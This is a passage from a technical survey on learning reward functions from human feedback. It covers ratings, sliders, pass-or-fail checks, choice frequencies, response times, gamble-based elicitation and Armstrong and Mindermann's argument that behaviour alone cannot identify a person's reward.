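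Elahi and colleagues prove that the total loss from suboptimal episodes grows roughly with the square root of their number. The proof assumes that enough data determine all the weights. But adding the same vector to every level's weights leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so data can determine the weights only if a convention fixes one level's weights. This ambiguity does not affect the average score.

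They tested a simplified version on an eight-by-eight grid where the agent had 50 steps to collect three coins and reach a goal while avoiding a danger cell. Simulated scores had four or six levels. Across 20 runs of 6,000 episodes, the agent learned to score well, though replacing some scores with random levels slowed its learning. These random replacements pull every average towards the middle of the scale by the same proportion, so they do not change which policy has the highest average. The experiments did not include two-level scores for comparison, so they do not show how much the extra levels helped.

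Pooling ratings from several people requires them to share the same cut-offs. If a strict person gives b a 3 and a lenient one gives c a 4, the pooled ratings put c above b under both R₁ and R₂. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give this problem with five-point ratings of language model responses as a reason to use yes-or-no questions about specific qualities, such as whether a response is concise. They extracted the answers from written reviews and dropped the 13.8% that described a quality as partly present, because "partly" could mean anything from 10% to 90%. Each yes-or-no question has only one cut-off, but people can still disagree about where it lies.

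Simulated ratings usually avoid these difficulties by construction. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared ratings with comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of feedback about groups of similar steps. They used ten simulated control tasks and 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps for each dataset. To produce ratings from 1 to 10, they divided the range of discounted returns into ten equal intervals. They then trained the reward model so that its predicted rewards over a clip added up to the rating. Equal intervals suit this method because they make the ratings rise linearly with the return, apart from rounding, which would not be true of ratings from a person with unequal cut-offs.

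In these tests, several kinds of feedback, including ratings, trained agents about as well as comparisons did. Noise reduced the correlation between learned and true rewards more for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions of groups of steps. A high correlation did not guarantee good behaviour. Learned rewards for a simulated ant correlated closely with the true rewards but produced poor agents. Learned rewards for a simulated humanoid were less accurate but produced nearly expert agents.

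Metz and colleagues also generated ratings from how far a clip fell short of an expert, using the expert's estimates of the state values. In the locomotion tasks, these ratings closely tracked those based on return, because the expert's values at the start and end of a clip were often almost equal. For steady running, it may therefore make little difference whether a person rates the rewards in a clip or the quality of its decisions.

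### Sliders with an unknown end point

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses sliders that record the strength of a preference. It assumes that the slider's position, between −1 and 1, equals the difference in reward divided by a saturation point. Any difference beyond that point puts the slider at one end. The saturation point varies between people, and the learner does not know it.

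With a saturation point of 10, a person under R₁ moves the slider to 0.1 when comparing a with b and to 1 when comparing a with c. Under R₂ the positions are 0.9 and 1. With a saturation point of 5, they are 0.2 and 1 under R₁, but both are 1 under R₂, so the slider no longer shows that the two differences under R₂ are unequal. Positions short of the end reveal the ratios of differences even when the saturation point is unknown, while a position at the end shows only that the difference is at least as large as the saturation point.

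Wilde and colleagues describe a reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a robot's speed and the height of its path. An error-free choice between two paths rules out the weights that favour the rejected one, but it doesn't reduce the dimension of the set of possible weights. If the user instead shows the strength of the preference on a slider, any position short of the end gives an equation, which removes one dimension. With n weights and an unknown saturation point, n independent equations determine the weights and the saturation point up to a common scale. Real sliders move in steps, so each equation becomes a narrow band of possible values.

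A driving simulation with ten features compared a fine slider with one that had only three positions (prefer the first path, about equal, prefer the second), using 284 simulated runs for each. After 20 questions selected to be informative, the cosine similarity between the learned and true weights was 0.86 with the fine slider and 0.77 with three positions. The difference in the learned path's reward was smaller, at 100% of the maximum with the fine slider and 97% with three positions. Most of the extra information about the weights therefore made little difference to the best path.

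Wilde and colleagues also ran two studies, with 18 and 14 participants, in which people trained a robot to serve a drink. After ten questions, rewards learned from the fine slider predicted new slider answers significantly better. But participants did not rate the resulting robot paths significantly higher, and they found the fine slider harder to use. The noise in their answers was large, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. Wilde and colleagues take this noise as a sign that their model of how people place the slider may be inaccurate.

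### Pass-or-fail outcomes

A pass-or-fail outcome has two values, like an optimality label, but it records whether an attempt succeeded rather than whether the action was the best available. Repeated attempts therefore reveal how often each action succeeds. Suppose three actions succeed 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. Error-free labels mark only the first as optimal, however often the person repeats them. The average outcomes approach 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, so if success is worth 1 and failure 0, the actions fall short of the best one by 0, 0.1 and 0.8. With about 100 attempts at each of the first two actions, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 0.05, half the true difference.

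If an action is only the start of an attempt, its success rate also depends on what the learner does next. The average then estimates Q^π rather than Q\*, and a promising first step can look useless because the learner fails later. The scores for waiting depended on the current policy in the same way.

Many developers train language models on such outcomes, using a program to check answers to mathematics or coding problems. Wang and colleagues note that these checkers can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours". If a checker rejects a fixed 20% of correct answers, the success rates above become 0.72, 0.64 and 0.08. The second action's shortfall from the first is still an eighth of the third's. If the checker makes this error only for the first action, the first two rates become 0.72 and 0.8, and the second action looks better.

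### One unknown response curve

With comparisons, the learner may not know how differences in value turn into choice frequencies. Boltzmann choice assumes a logistic curve with a known β. A weaker assumption is that a person prefers x to y with probability F(u(x) − u(y)), where u is the value of an option and F is an unknown increasing function that is the same for every pair. A larger difference then always produces a higher frequency, so the learner can still rank the differences from the frequencies.

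This is enough to distinguish R₁ from R₂. Under R₁, the person chooses b over c more often than a over b, because the reward gaps are 9 and 1. Under R₂, the reverse is true. But rewards of 10, 6 and 0 would put the differences in the same order as R₁ does. If the learner sets a at 10 and c at 0 by convention, it can infer from the three comparisons only that b is above 5.

Adding more options narrows the range of possible values for b. If the person prefers a to d exactly as often as d to c, then d is worth 5. An option e halfway between a and d is worth 7.5, and b beats e more than half the time under R₁, so b must be worth more than 7.5. Each new midpoint halves the interval, and after seven midpoints the learner knows b's value to within 0.08.

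*Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (Debreu, 1958) gives conditions under which choice frequencies determine the whole scale in this way. One is that there are enough options that, whenever some beat a given option more often than a chosen frequency and others beat it less often, some option beats it with exactly that frequency. Another is that if the person prefers a to b at least as often as c to d, the person also prefers a to c at least as often as b to d. These two comparisons correspond to the same inequality between values, rearranged. When the conditions hold, the frequencies determine the values up to a choice of zero and unit.

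A learner can use the consistency condition to check part of the model without knowing F. But with only a few options, the frequencies usually give inequalities rather than exact values.

The method also needs differences that overlap or add up. In a task with only two actions in each state, a person might take the better action 73% of the time in one state and 57% in another. The worse action's shortfall is larger in the first state, but it could be three times the shortfall in the second or only slightly more. No third action connects the two shortfalls, so any increasing transformation of them fits the choices equally well if F changes to match.

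### When noise varies between pairs

Some pairs are harder to compare than others, perhaps because the options differ in many ways. A choice frequency of 62% could then come from a small difference with little noise or a large difference with a lot of noise. If the noise is symmetric, the more frequent choice is still the better option, but a higher frequency no longer implies a larger difference. Without symmetry, the frequencies may not even identify the better option. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) defines a preference by the average of a fluctuating utility and shows that choice frequencies alone then reveal no preference between any two options.

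They illustrate this with a person choosing between a lottery ticket that pays 20 with probability 1/20 and a safe payment of 1. The person values an amount m at m^α, where α varies with their attitude to risk and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4. They choose the safe payment 60% of the time. But the ticket is so much better when α is high that its utility, averaged over all values of α, is about 0.05 higher.

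This example depends on how utilities at different values of α are compared. The formula always gives the safe payment a utility of 1. If instead the prize of 20 had a utility of 1 at every α, each choice would stay the same, but the safe payment would have the higher average utility, by about 0.05. So the example shows that frequencies don't determine average utility, and that the average needs a common unit, which can't be inferred from the choices.

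Response times can replace some assumptions about noise. People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that decision time falls as the momentary difference in utility grows, without assuming how quickly it falls. Under their test, x has at least as high an average utility as y if, by every possible deadline, the person has chosen x at least as often as y. Large differences in favour of y would have produced many fast choices of y.

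The test is inconclusive in the lottery example. About a fifth of all decisions are ticket choices made faster than any choice of the safe payment, but with no deadline the safe payment gets 60% of choices and the ticket 40%. A learner using the test therefore avoids the wrong conclusion it would draw by assuming symmetric noise.

If the noise is symmetric but varies between pairs, response times can also recover the order of the differences. Suppose a person chooses z over x with probability p, where p is above one half. Let t be the time by which the person has chosen z in a share 1 − p of all decisions. If p is 80%, t is the time by which the person has made the fastest quarter of the choices of z. By symmetry, the momentary difference exceeds twice its average as often as it falls below zero, and both happen with probability 1 − p. So t is the response time for twice the average difference,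 and a shorter t means a larger difference. A shorter average response time doesn't necessarily mean a larger difference.

These results rely on an assumption about response times instead of assumptions about noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that their main test remains valid when response times contain independent noise, but a habit of quickly picking the option on the left could still make its result wrong. *ResponseRank* applies response times to reward learning more cautiously, treating a faster answer as a sign of a stronger preference only within groups of similar comparisons. *Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses response times in surveys to compare the preferences of groups and to measure biases in how people respond.

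## Recovering numbers from yes-or-no answers by varying the decision

In the running example, error-free labels can't distinguish R₁ from R₂, however often the person repeats them, unless the learner changes the decision. Suppose the learner instead offers a choice between b for certain and a gamble that gives a with probability p and c otherwise. The gamble is worth 10p under both rewards, while b is worth 9 under R₁ and 1 under R₂. The person therefore prefers the gamble once p exceeds 0.9 under R₁ or 0.1 under R₂. At p = 0.5, the person chooses b under R₁ and the gamble under R₂, so one question distinguishes the two rewards.

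More questions locate the switch for any value of b between c and a. Under R₁, the person keeps b at probabilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 and takes the gamble at 0.9375, so the switch lies between 0.875 and 0.9375. Each answer halves the interval, which is 1/1,024 wide, or about 0.001, after ten answers. Each answer is still a binary optimality label, but the learner obtains cardinal information because the decisions use different probabilities.

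### Why gambles measure value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* credits this method to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who also proved when it works. Their theorem concerns a person who compares gambles with known probabilities and whose preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two gambles.
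- **Transitivity:** if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if B is at least as good as A, replacing A with B inside a larger gamble never makes that gamble worse.

The person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when the person maximises the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

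The proof constructs the function from the same kind of question as above. It assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, each other outcome is exactly as good as some chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, and that chance becomes its utility. By independence, the person doesn't mind if each outcome in a gamble is replaced by its equivalent chance. Under R₁, for example, an even chance of b or c becomes a 45% chance of a, with c otherwise. Every gamble reduces this way to a single chance of the best outcome, equal to the gamble's expected utility, and the person prefers the larger chance. A switch at 0.9 therefore means b's utility is nine tenths of the way from c's to a's.

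Utility in this sense includes the person's attitude to risk. If someone prefers £5 for certain to an even chance of £10 or nothing, their utility for £5 is more than halfway between their utilities for nothing and £10, even if each extra pound pleases them equally. These utilities suit a learner that maximises expected reward, but they may differ from the strength of preference the person reports on a slider.

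Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem to tasks with many steps. In their Theorem 3.12, a person compares probability distributions over complete trajectories by expected total reward and makes no errors. Unlimited answers determine the reward except for its scale, shaping by a Φ that has the same value in every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable steps. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem fixes every trajectory's total up to a common scale and constant. Changing the scale multiplies all the rewards by the same number, and changing the constant is equivalent to this kind of shaping.

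Boltzmann comparisons of complete trajectories leave the same ambiguity if β is unknown. Error-free choices between gambles thus provide the same information as those comparisons, without relying on the person's mistakes. But the theorem allows distributions that no policy could produce, such as a walk that is certain to be rainy, so the learner has to ask about these hypothetically.

### Answers that contain mistakes

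When each answer halves the interval, one wrong answer permanently excludes the true value. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people's choices between gambles are about 75–85% consistent on average. If 80% consistency means giving the same answer twice 80% of the time, and errors are independent and equally common on every question, each answer is right about 89% of the time. All ten answers would then be right about 30% of the time.

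Errors are probably most common near the switch, where the two options are almost equally good. Under R₁ with β = 0.5, a Boltzmann chooser offered p = 0.899 picks b only 50.1% of the time. Even if every question is close to the switch, the learner needs about 64 answers to locate it with a standard error of 0.05, and about 160,000 for 0.001.

Gambles still have an advantage over ordinary choice frequencies. The learner has to know the response curve to convert a frequency of 62% into a shortfall, but it can find the switch without knowing the curve, by finding the probability at which the person picks each option half the time. Under R₁ that probability is 0.9 for any β and any symmetric noise, even if some pairs are harder to compare than others.

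Chen and Liu estimate the utility function and the noise level together. They set the lowest utility to 0 and the highest to 1, which separates the noise from the scale of the utilities. They also require the function to be increasing and concave, which means that the person never prefers a gamble to receiving its average payoff for certain. This restriction helps when there are few answers, but it would distort the estimate for someone who enjoys risk. Their error bounds depend on which gambles the person has compared, so the bounds also help in choosing the questions. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) focuses on choosing the questions. It represents the possible utility functions as a polyhedron and looks for pairs of lotteries that divide it.

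### Building the gambles into an environment

A learner can also change the person's environment so that actions become gambles, then watch what the person does. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study a learner that sets the transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and observes an optimal policy in each resulting environment. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the tasks never end.

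Amin and Singh separate two reasons why behaviour may not identify a reward. *Representational unidentifiability* covers rewards that differ only in scale and an added constant. These lead to the same optimal policies in every environment, so Amin and Singh treat them as the same incentives in different units. They also include the constant reward here, because no experiment can rule it out. *Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two rewards fit all the behaviour observed so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment. In the running example, R₁ and rewards of 20, 18 and 0 differ only in representation, while distinguishing R₁ from R₂ requires another experiment.

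Their algorithm removes all the experimental unidentifiability, to any desired precision, if the true reward is not constant:

1. Arrange the states in pairs and let the person either stay in a state or move to its partner. The choice shows which state has the higher reward. Each environment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
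2. Make the best and worst states permanent. In every other state, let the person either stay or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise.
3. Adjust α separately for each state, halving the interval each time.

For d states, this method recovers every reward to within ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, using a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε). With 1,000 states and ε = 0.001, it takes about 10 environments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 10 for the gambles. Each environment requires the person to make a decision in almost every state, so the gambles alone involve nearly 10,000 decisions.

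Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, so they also study a learner that must choose from a limited set of environments. The learner picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of compatible rewards, whatever the outcome. It needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy to eliminate almost as much volume.

The tests of this approach used ten-by-ten mazes in which the learner could only place walls. Walls can't create gambles, but discounting lets distances serve a similar purpose. Suppose a person walks 4 steps to y instead of 11 steps to x, and no other state has a reward. If γ is 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of x. If the learner knows γ, it can move the walls to change the distances and narrow the range of possible ratios. In the tests, one state was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest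 were worth 0. The best single-maze method had an average maximum error above 5.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) continues this work and aims to generalise to new tasks instead of only imitating behaviour in tasks already seen.

### Shaping across environments

Whether a new environment can expose potential shaping depends on which variables the reward can be a function of. In the earlier two-decision task, rewards of 0, 0, 10 and 0 for waiting, stopping, taking and refusing have the same shortfalls as the shaped rewards of −90, −9, 100 and 90. Suppose the environment changes so that waiting reaches the prize only half the time and otherwise ends the task. With γ = 0.9, waiting is then worth 4.5 under the original reward, and stopping is worth 0. Under the shaped reward, waiting is worth −90 + 45 = −45, and stopping is worth −9. Waiting is optimal under the original reward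 and stopping is optimal under the shaped one, so a single label now distinguishes them.

This calculation assumes that waiting has a reward of −90 even when it ends the task. If the reward can depend on the next state, shaping changes it to −9 when waiting ends the task. Waiting is then worth −4.5 on average, which is still 4.5 better than stopping, as under the original reward. Shaping of this kind preserves the optimal actions in every environment with the same discount, so no choice of such environments can reveal it. Amin and Singh rule it out by requiring the reward to depend only on the state.

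Changing the discount can distinguish the original reward from the shaped one. With γ = 0.5 in the original environment, waiting is worth 5 more than stopping under the original reward but 31 less under the shaped one. Cao and colleagues prove that noisy choices under two different discounts, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. Changing a person's discount is usually harder than changing an environment such as a maze.

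### Choosing environments for a noisy demonstrator

In practice, a learner has a limited choice of environments and a limited number of demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing environments under these limits. It assumes that the demonstrator follows the maximum entropy model with a known noise level and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The learner first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the weights that are still uncertain and that affect behaviour in at least one of the available environments.

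After the initial cycling, the bound on the loss from using the learned reward falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This rate applies to the worst environment in the set and doesn't depend on the number of environments, although the initial cycling takes longer when there are more. In an environment outside the set, some error may remain permanently, because behaviour there may depend on combinations of weights that none of the available environments reveal. Assuming the wrong noise level also adds an error to the guarantee.

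In tests with 100 random mazes and a simulated demonstrator, a version that skipped the initial cycling needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. This version worked better than the full method, although the guarantee doesn't cover it. In another test, where every environment revealed the same information, selecting environments gave no advantage.

The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A maximum entropy demonstrator wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that the cells it can reach have equal rewards. An optimal demonstrator without this tendency could do anything there, so its behaviour would reveal much less.

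*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) also chooses scenarios by how much the person's behaviour would reveal, and extends the approach from single actions to longer demonstrations. For a question with two error-free answers, the expected information is greatest when both answers are equally likely. Halving the interval in the gamble makes them equally likely if every position of the switch is equally likely at the start.

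### Learning from decisions the learner didn't choose

People already make many decisions under uncertainty, and a learner can observe these without designing them. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that a patient is having one, given the test results. Let c be the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the loss from not treating a sick one, scaled so that they add up to one. Treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected loss of q(1 − c), so the doctor should treat whenever q is at least c. A doctor who starts treating when the probability reaches 10% regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

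One of these losses occurs when the patient is healthy and the other when the patient is sick. If the diagnosis were always certain, every competent doctor would treat only the sick patients, whatever the value of c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no algorithm could then reliably estimate c from any amount of data. When the diagnosis is uncertain, the doctor has to weigh one loss against the other, so the probability of sickness at which the doctor starts treating reveals the ratio of the two losses.

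Uncertainty alone is not sufficient, because some patients must have probabilities close to c. If every patient's probability is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the doctor treats them all, the learner can conclude only that c is no higher than the lowest probability it saw. The formal condition is that a patient's q falls within ε above c with probability at least p_c ε, and within ε below c with at least the same probability. The number p_c is roughly the density of patients around the switch. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner can then estimate c to within ε from

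**m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)**

decisions. The formula follows from the chance of seeing at least one patient in each of the two narrow intervals. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. An error of at most 0.001 takes about 3,700 decisions, compared with about ten when the learner chooses the gambles. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

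Laidlaw and Russell point out that people may find it hard to evaluate choices described in the abstract, which can bias their answers. Observed decisions, such as a doctor's treatment decisions, have the compensating advantage of avoiding this problem.

The method also works when the decision-maker makes some systematic mistakes. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but uses them as well as possible. If the learner is told this, it can recalculate each patient's probability from those two measurements and estimate c with the same bound. If it isn't told which data the doctor ignores, Laidlaw and Russell need an additional smoothness condition, and the number of decisions their guarantee requires grows with 1/ε².

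### Checking the assumptions

A learner that misjudges the person's beliefs will also misjudge the reward. If a doctor with c = 0.2 thinks every risk is twice as high as it is, the doctor starts treatment at a true risk of 10%. A doctor with accurate beliefs and c = 0.1 would behave the same way. Laidlaw and Russell avoid this problem by assuming that the doctor and the learner both know the true probabilities. Leonard Savage's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, instead derives both beliefs and utilities from choices, under its own axioms. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers how to infer both preferences and beliefs from behaviour.

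People may not use the stated probabilities correctly. Suppose a person treats every stated probability p as if it were p². Under R₂, the switch moves from 0.1 to about 0.32, and a learner that assumes the person maximizes expected value estimates b as about 3.2 instead of 1. If the distortion could be any increasing function, the learner could conclude from a single switch only that b lies between c and a.

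Overlapping questions can expose such errors. If R₁ also assigns 5 to an outcome d, a person who maximises expected value switches at 0.9 when comparing b with a gamble on a and c, and at 0.5 when comparing d with that gamble. These answers imply a switch at 0.8 between b and a gamble on a and d. The person who squares probabilities switches at 0.95 and 0.71 in the first two comparisons. Those answers would imply 0.82 in the third, but the person switches at 0.89. The mismatch shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one.

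The Allais paradox is a well-known failure of this kind. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If $0 has a utility of zero, the first preference implies that the utility of $2,400 is more than 33/34 of the utility of $2,500, and the second implies that it is less. No utility function fits both, so the learner's estimate depends on which question people are asked.

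The learner must also assume that the same reward applies in every decision. Laidlaw and Russell show how to check this by estimating c separately for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance. If the values differ, a single loss function doesn't describe the doctor's decisions.

Gambles can violate the assumption by changing how people feel about an outcome. If losing a gamble makes c worse by 2, the switch under R₂ moves from 0.1 to 0.25, and the learner overestimates b. The learner can treat "c after losing a gamble" as a separate outcome, but the answers then measure b against that outcome instead of c.

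## What can be learned without knowing how people answer

Overlapping questions can expose a false assumption about how a person answers, but every such test relies on other assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that a learner can infer nothing about a person's reward if it assumes nothing about how the person turns that reward into behaviour. This holds even if the learner can predict everything the person would do.

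### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that takes any reward and returns a policy. The planner contains the person's skills, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. They set aside the problem of limited data by assuming that the learner already knows π and only has to work out which pair produced it.

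Their Theorem 1 shows that every reward can be paired with a planner that returns the observed policy π. The proof defines a planner that returns π whatever the reward is. Behaviour can rule out a planner that wouldn't return π for any reward, but it can't rule out a reward.

Suppose a person in the running example always takes a. R₁ explains this if the planner picks the best action. Rewards of 0, 9 and 10 for a, b and c explain it if the planner picks the worst action, and any rewards explain it if the planner picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet. Watching the person in more environments wouldn't help, because a planner can specify what to do in each of them. Bayes' rule doesn't help either, because to calculate how likely π is under a given reward, the learner needs a probability for each planner, which it can't get from π. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David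 Hume's argument that what ought to be can't be deduced from what is.

An agent that acts on such a reward could do great damage. The regret of a policy under a reward is the best possible expected total minus the total that the policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy π the agent follows,

**max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R).**

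To see why, let R′ be the reward that allows the largest regret, M. If we add the agent's regret under R′ to its regret under −R′, the agent's own totals cancel, leaving the best possible total under R′ plus the best possible total under −R′. This sum is at least M, so one of the two regrets must be at least M/2. For example, if there are two actions, each worth between −1 and 1, then M is 2. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin has a worst-case regret of 1, and no other policy has a lower one.

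The bound describes the worst case over all rewards, so it doesn't imply that a large loss is likely. Any probabilities over planners would allow a better estimate, but the learner has to get them from somewhere other than the behaviour.

### Labels, choices and ratings

Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove Theorem 1 for other kinds of feedback, but the same proof works if the planner is replaced with an answering rule, which takes a reward and returns the full table of answers or answer probabilities. For any table and any reward, a rule that returns that table for every reward is consistent with both.

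Even when a person's answers depend on their reward, feedback that seems to support R₁ can also come from someone with the opposite reward, −R₁, as the next table shows. −R₁ assigns −10, −9 and 0 to a, b and c.

| Feedback | How a person with −R₁ could give it |
|---|---|
| Only a has the label "optimal" | The person puts that label on the worst action |
| Choices of 62.0%, 37.6% and 0.4% | The person chooses worse actions more often |
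| Ratings of 3, 2 and 1 | The person thinks that 1 is the top of the scale |
| A switch from b to the gamble on a and c at p = 0.9 | The person picks the option with the lower expected reward |

Earlier results with a partly unknown response curve avoided this problem because they still assumed that the curve was increasing.

### The sign of the reward

In a single decision, Boltzmann choice depends on β and R only through their product, and

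**βR = (−β)(−R).**

A person with R₁ and β = 0.5 therefore makes the same choices as one with −R₁ and β = −0.5, even though a is the best action under R₁ and the worst under −R₁. Graded feedback reveals the relative sizes of the gaps but not which end of the scale is good. If the learner guesses the wrong sign, it takes c, and a person with R₁ loses 10.

Longer tasks need a small adjustment, because the best future under −R is the worst future under R. In the earlier task with the prize, a person with β = 0.1 waits 71% of the time and takes the prize 73% of the time. Reversing every reward and setting β to −0.1 doesn't reproduce these rates, since the person would then wait only half the time. But with β = −0.1, rewards of −9 for waiting, −10 for taking the prize and 0 for stopping or refusing reproduce them exactly. In general, each action's new reward is its shortfall minus the largest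 shortfall in that state. Every state then has a value of zero, and the actions the person takes most often are the worst under the new rewards.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a version that works for any planner. They define −p as the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative, so (−p)(−R) = p(R).

A reversed reward doesn't always require such a perverse planner. In their poker example, Alice holds a full house and Bob can beat her only with one unlikely hand, although he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. She is rational in both cases and makes the same move, but her rewards are opposite. An observer could normally tell the two apart by watching her play when she knows Bob's hand, but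 only by assuming that she then acts on what she knows.

### Does a preference for simplicity help?

Impossibility results of this kind often disappear once the learner prefers simple explanations, the principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. They then build three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy π:

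| Planner | Reward | What an agent maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Anything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | Copy the person, including any mistakes |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | Avoid whatever the person does |

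Their Proposition 7 states that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit. Applying the planner in the simplest compatible pair to its reward gives π. Turning π into any of the degenerate pairs takes only a few more instructions, such as a search for the largest number in a list. If c is the length of those instructions, no degenerate pair is more than c longer than the simplest pair. Proposition 8 applies the same reasoning to flipping signs. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two negations, so the lengths of these two pairs also differ by at most c.

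Both propositions are proven, but they apply only to programming languages in which c is small. Someone could invent a language in which the program for the correct pair is a single character, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Even a small c can matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a ten-bit difference means odds of about 1,000 to 1. The propositions show that the lengths are close, which doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are.

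The propositions also don't locate the intended pair, the one that people would accept as a sensible account of what the person wants and where the person goes wrong. Conjecture 9 is that this pair is much more complex than the simplest ones, so that Occam's razor would reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture with three informal arguments:

- Human biases are complicated. In one experiment, digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The intended pair has to specify the strength of such effects for each person and product.
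- Judgements of rationality vary, so choosing one adds information that π doesn't contain. When Slovic and Tversky presented the Allais paradox in 1974, people disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.
- Nobody has found a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour, although people have studied rationality for thousands of years.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't penalise the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than π itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs in the table, but a learner could still use the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others.

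### Could the intended pair be the simplest?

Critics of Conjecture 9 can accept both propositions and still hold that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the person's behaviour. If so, the shortest description of π is "apply this planner to this reward". The degenerate pairs have to include a description of π, so they would be slightly longer than the intended pair, and Occam's razor would favour the intended one.

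None of the three informal arguments rules this out. Human biases may be complicated, but so is human behaviour, and only the difference in length matters. The intended pair contains information that π lacks, but so does every other way of generating π, including the shortest. The search has been long, but physicists haven't found a complete theory of the universe either, and few people conclude from this that the true theory is needlessly complex.

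A physical theory combines laws with initial conditions, and it also has degenerate versions. One has empty initial conditions and a law that lists everything that ever happens. Another puts the whole list into the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest theory, because they can use that theory to generate the list. If the existence of such short degenerate versions were enough to defeat Occam's razor for preferences, it should also defeat it for physics.

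One answer is that physicists mainly want predictions, and a degenerate theory can predict perfectly. Someone learning a reward already has perfect predictions of behaviour but needs R itself, because an agent will maximise R without using p. Physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, though, and a law that merely lists events gives absurd answers. The comparison with reward learning is weaker here than it looks, because π already specifies what the person would do in every hypothetical situation. Even with unlimited data of that sort, which would complete the physicist's work, the learner would still have to separate the reward from the planner.

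Another answer starts from Armstrong and Mindermann's point that the intended pair determines how far the person falls short of the best policy in every state. For the degenerate pairs, this shortfall is trivial, either zero everywhere or the same at every step. The intended pair can be as short as the degenerate pairs only if a simple program can calculate a person's biases from their behaviour, and nobody has found one. This is evidence for Conjecture 9, but it doesn't settle the question, because the shortest program for human behaviour may already work by combining human wants with human biases. The intended pair would then need no extra code for the biases.

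The critics have more difficulty explaining the sign of the reward, because a program that maximises a reward is as long as one that minimises a cost. They can argue that a double negation makes any theory longer, in physics as elsewhere, so Occam's razor removes it, but neither program obviously has the extra negation. Such a choice affects only the notation in physics. Here an agent maximises one part of the explanation, so the wrong choice makes it pursue what the person least wants.

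The dispute is therefore about Conjecture 9, which nobody has proved or refuted. It doesn't affect Theorem 1, since a preference for simplicity is itself an assumption about planners and rewards. The shortest program for human behaviour may also not divide into a planner and a reward. People would then have to decide which parts of the program an agent should serve and which to correct.

### Assumptions that break the tie

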